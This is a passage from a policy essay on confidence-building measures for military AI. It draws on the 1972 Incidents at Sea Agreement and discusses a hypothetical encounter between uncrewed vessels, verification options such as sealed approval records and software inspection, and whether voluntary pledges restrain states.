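Most of these texts are confidence-building measures, which suit rivals who want to keep their arms but avoid starting a war by mistake. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early to limit military AI, because governments are still working out what they want from it, and that confidence-building measures could come first.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 is the usual model for such agreements. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other, cut across each other's bows and sometimes collided. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker scraped against Soviet ships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. Pilots flew low over the other side's ships and practised attacks on them, which left captains seconds to decide whether an attack was an exercise.

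The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the two navies negotiated in 1971 and 1972. John Warner, the US navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy, signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, the day before their leaders signed the ABM Treaty. It has four main parts:

- Ships stay clear of the other side's formations, and a ship that is shadowing another keeps far enough away not to endanger it.
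- Crews do not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and do not shine searchlights at their bridges.
- Ships use agreed signals to announce what they are about to do.
- The navies exchange information about incidents through their attachés and meet every year to review them.

Serious incidents became much rarer after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, according to the US Navy. Relations between the two countries were also improving at the time, which might explain some of the change. But the navies kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when most other contacts between the two countries had deteriorated. The agreement did not provide for inspectors or limit weapons, and it did not prevent deliberate confrontations. In 1988, for example, two Soviet ships bumped two American ships that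 had entered waters the Soviet Union claimed near Crimea.

Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous craft in a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Governments would agree how such craft should behave near each other, mark them so that others could recognise them, and perhaps keep them out of sensitive areas. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz adds that governments could also use the agreement to share information about where militaries deploy machine-learning systems. He thinks it could build on the American–Chinese talks about incidents at sea, which had resumed by the time of the Lima meeting.

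### An encounter between two uncrewed vessels

Suppose an armed, uncrewed American vessel is following an uncrewed Chinese one in the South China Sea to record its sound. The American software is designed to keep its vessel within 800 metres of the other. The Chinese software treats any unknown craft within 1,000 metres as a threat and steers towards it to drive it away. The American software classifies a craft on a collision course as an attacker and may fire if no operator responds.

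If both vessels are travelling towards each other at 20 knots, they cover the 1,000 metres between them in around 50 seconds. Their operators, hundreds of kilometres away, could easily need longer to notice the alert, look at the picture and perhaps call a superior. The vessels may therefore collide or exchange fire even though both programs worked as their engineers intended and nobody ordered an attack. Afterwards each government has to guess whether the other side's vessel malfunctioned, followed its programming or obeyed an officer.

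With an agreement on autonomous incidents, the same meeting might go as follows:

1. Each vessel broadcasts a signal that identifies its owner and shows that it has no crew.
2. The vessel that is following keeps at least 2,000 metres away.
3. If the distance shrinks anyway, both vessels slow to 5 knots, hold their fire and alert their operators. The last 1,000 metres now take more than three minutes.
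4. If they still collide, the two navies talk at once over an agreed line and later compare the vessels' recorded tracks.

This version departs most from the original by including an agreed distance. The 1972 text gave no minimum distance and relied on captains' good judgment. Soviet negotiators had asked for fixed distances, and the Americans refused. A programmer cannot easily turn "caution and prudence" into code, so an agreement on autonomous craft would probably need a fixed distance of the kind the US Navy rejected.

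Fixed rules also make a vessel easy to exploit. If the captain of a Chinese patrol boat can rely on an American craft to slow down and hold its fire, he can herd it out of an area or block its path. Each navy would therefore want exceptions to the rules, and each exception would make its craft harder to predict.

Past incidents suggest that uncrewed craft are harassed more often than they cause accidents. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater glider off the Philippines while its mother ship was nearby, and China returned it five days later. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and damaged its propeller, and its operators had to crash it into the water. The Incidents at Sea Agreement, still in force between the two countries, did not stop the pilots. Neither case led to fighting, very likely because nobody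 was aboard the glider or the drone. An encounter between two uncrewed vessels may therefore be less dangerous than it sounds, unless one of them is armed and a crewed ship is close by.

China also objects to American surveillance near its coast, and Chinese officials have long suspected that safety rules mainly make this surveillance safer for the Americans. The Soviet Union had less reason to doubt such rules in 1972, since its own ships were following American fleets around the world.

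### What outsiders could check

A rule on conduct needs little verification, because each navy can see what the other's vessels do. Limits on the weapons themselves would need much more verification, and inspectors cannot physically measure software as they measured missiles.

Satellites could count large uncrewed submarines and ships in dock, and drone-launching vehicles if these look distinctive, but not small drones, which many scattered workshops build in huge numbers. Even an accurate count of small drones would be out of date within days, because each attack drone makes only one successful strike. A count also would not show what the software may decide.

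**Observing tests.** Watching from a distance worked for missile flights, but a drone that chooses its own target looks like a piloted one from outside. Whether it has a communications link is a better clue. A drone with no antenna and no fibre-optic cable cannot receive a human's approval in its last minute of flight, and investigators could see from the wreckage that the drones sent to Zaporizhzhia had no antennas. But an old cruise missile that flies to fixed coordinates needs no link either, so the lack of one shows that nobody could intervene, not that software picked the target. The presence of an antenna proves even less, because the drone may still select its target without human input.

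In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep sealed records of human approval for every attack. When an operator approves a target, the system saves the operator's identity, the time and the sensor image, then computes a "hash" of the record, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The army sends only the hash to an international body, which learns nothing about the attack from it. If a strike later looks suspicious, the army hands over the full record and inspectors compute the hash again. A match proves that nobody has edited the record since the army sent the original hash.

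The method cannot prove that the record was true when it was made. An army could leave out some attacks, or have a program press the button in an officer's name. A genuine approval may also mean little if it was rushed. If 20 officers working 12 hours each approve 1,000 targets in a day, they have about 14 minutes per target, while two officers would have less than a minute and a half. The records could at least show how long each approval took, which would make it possible to check compliance with a minimum review time. But opening them would also show a rival what the army's sensors can see.

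**Inspecting software.** Inspectors could use the same kind of code to check that a drone runs an approved program. They would not have to examine every drone. If 1 per cent of a fleet of 10,000 ran banned software, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of the offenders about 95 per cent of the time:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

This works only if the owner cannot change the software before the inspectors arrive. If loading a new version takes ten minutes per drone and inspectors give a day's notice, a crew of 70 could replace the banned version across the whole fleet, then restore it after the inspectors leave. Surprise visits would help, but governments resist them most because proving compliance that way can expose secrets.

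Inspectors would also have to know what an approved program does. A neural network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers, and reading them does not reveal whether the network would attack a person holding a shovel. Inspectors could run the network on test images, but they would miss anything the tests did not include. Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to work on such problems.

Most recent technical proposals deal with a different target. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, looks at AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips. It describes six partly independent checks, including security features built into the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. Many of these devices do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested. Like controls on chips, the devices might one day help control the large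 models inside systems such as Maven, but not small drones. Whistleblowers, however, could report on a drone workshop as well as on a data centre.

### How the measures compare

| Measure | States needed | What a rival would learn | Possible now? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human control over nuclear use | Two to start, nine to cover every arsenal | Nothing | Yes, the United States and China have stated it |
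| AI incident channel | Two | Only what the sender reports | Agreed, but details are missing |
| Conduct rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft | Two for each agreement | Which craft have no crew and how they react at close range | Yes |
| Advance notice of large autonomous exercises | Two | Time and place | Yes |
| Cap on large uncrewed vessels | The few navies that build them | Numbers and bases, which satellites mostly show | Easy to check, but navies are still expanding |
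| Sealed records of human approval | All sides in a likely war | Sensor images and speed of decisions, when opened | Only after trials |
| Software inspection | All states with the weapon | How the weapon finds targets, and so how to fool it | No |

The measures that governments could adopt now would reveal little about their militaries, but they would not limit any weapons. The exception is a cap on large uncrewed vessels, which would limit weapons and be fairly easy to verify. The cap would be politically difficult because China has more shipyard capacity than the United States and so would gain less from equal numbers, while the United States would be unlikely to accept unequal ones.

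### Whether such pledges restrain anyone

Critics can fairly object that governments sign these texts because they require no concessions. No evidence suggests that Biden or Xi had planned to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, so neither gave anything up in Lima. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, welcomed the line on nuclear war in the three-power Shenzhen declaration but told reporters that "we need much more than rhetoric", according to The Korea Times. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* makes the more practical criticism that an endorsement by two leaders "produces a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds for an alert and act on it.

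The objection is right about the Shenzhen understanding as it stands, but it does not apply equally to every pledge, because some rules are worth keeping even if nobody enforces them. Suppose a navy gains 1 by sending a vessel inside the agreed distance to record better data, and would lose 20 in a collision. If going closer raises the chance of a collision by 10 percentage points, the expected loss is 2, twice the gain. The navy is better off keeping its distance as long as it expects the other side to do the same. This is probably why the Incidents at Sea Agreement survived without inspectors, and it explains why a promise that is easy to make can still be useful, mainly by letting each side know which distance the other will keep.

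A promise that humans will approve each attack is different, because an army that skips the approval during a war may hit targets before they move, and it suffers for it only if its enemy finds out and can respond. Critics have the better argument here, at least until something like sealed records exists.

Governments also behave as though voluntary texts have consequences. The United States and China stayed out of the A Coruña principles, and the nuclear powers voted against the 2025 resolution or abstained. Apart from US and Chinese quarrels with signatories, they would have had no reason to do so if the texts had no effect. Their reluctance suggests they expect allies, courts or their own officials to cite such texts against them.

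Who negotiates an agreement can also affect whether it becomes routine practice. Naval officers wrote the 1972 rules, and their navies then trained captains to follow them. The American–Chinese dialogue on AI began inside trade talks, with the treasury secretary as its main American spokesman. Officers who command uncrewed vessels would have to take part before the two sides could agree on something as specific as a minimum distance.
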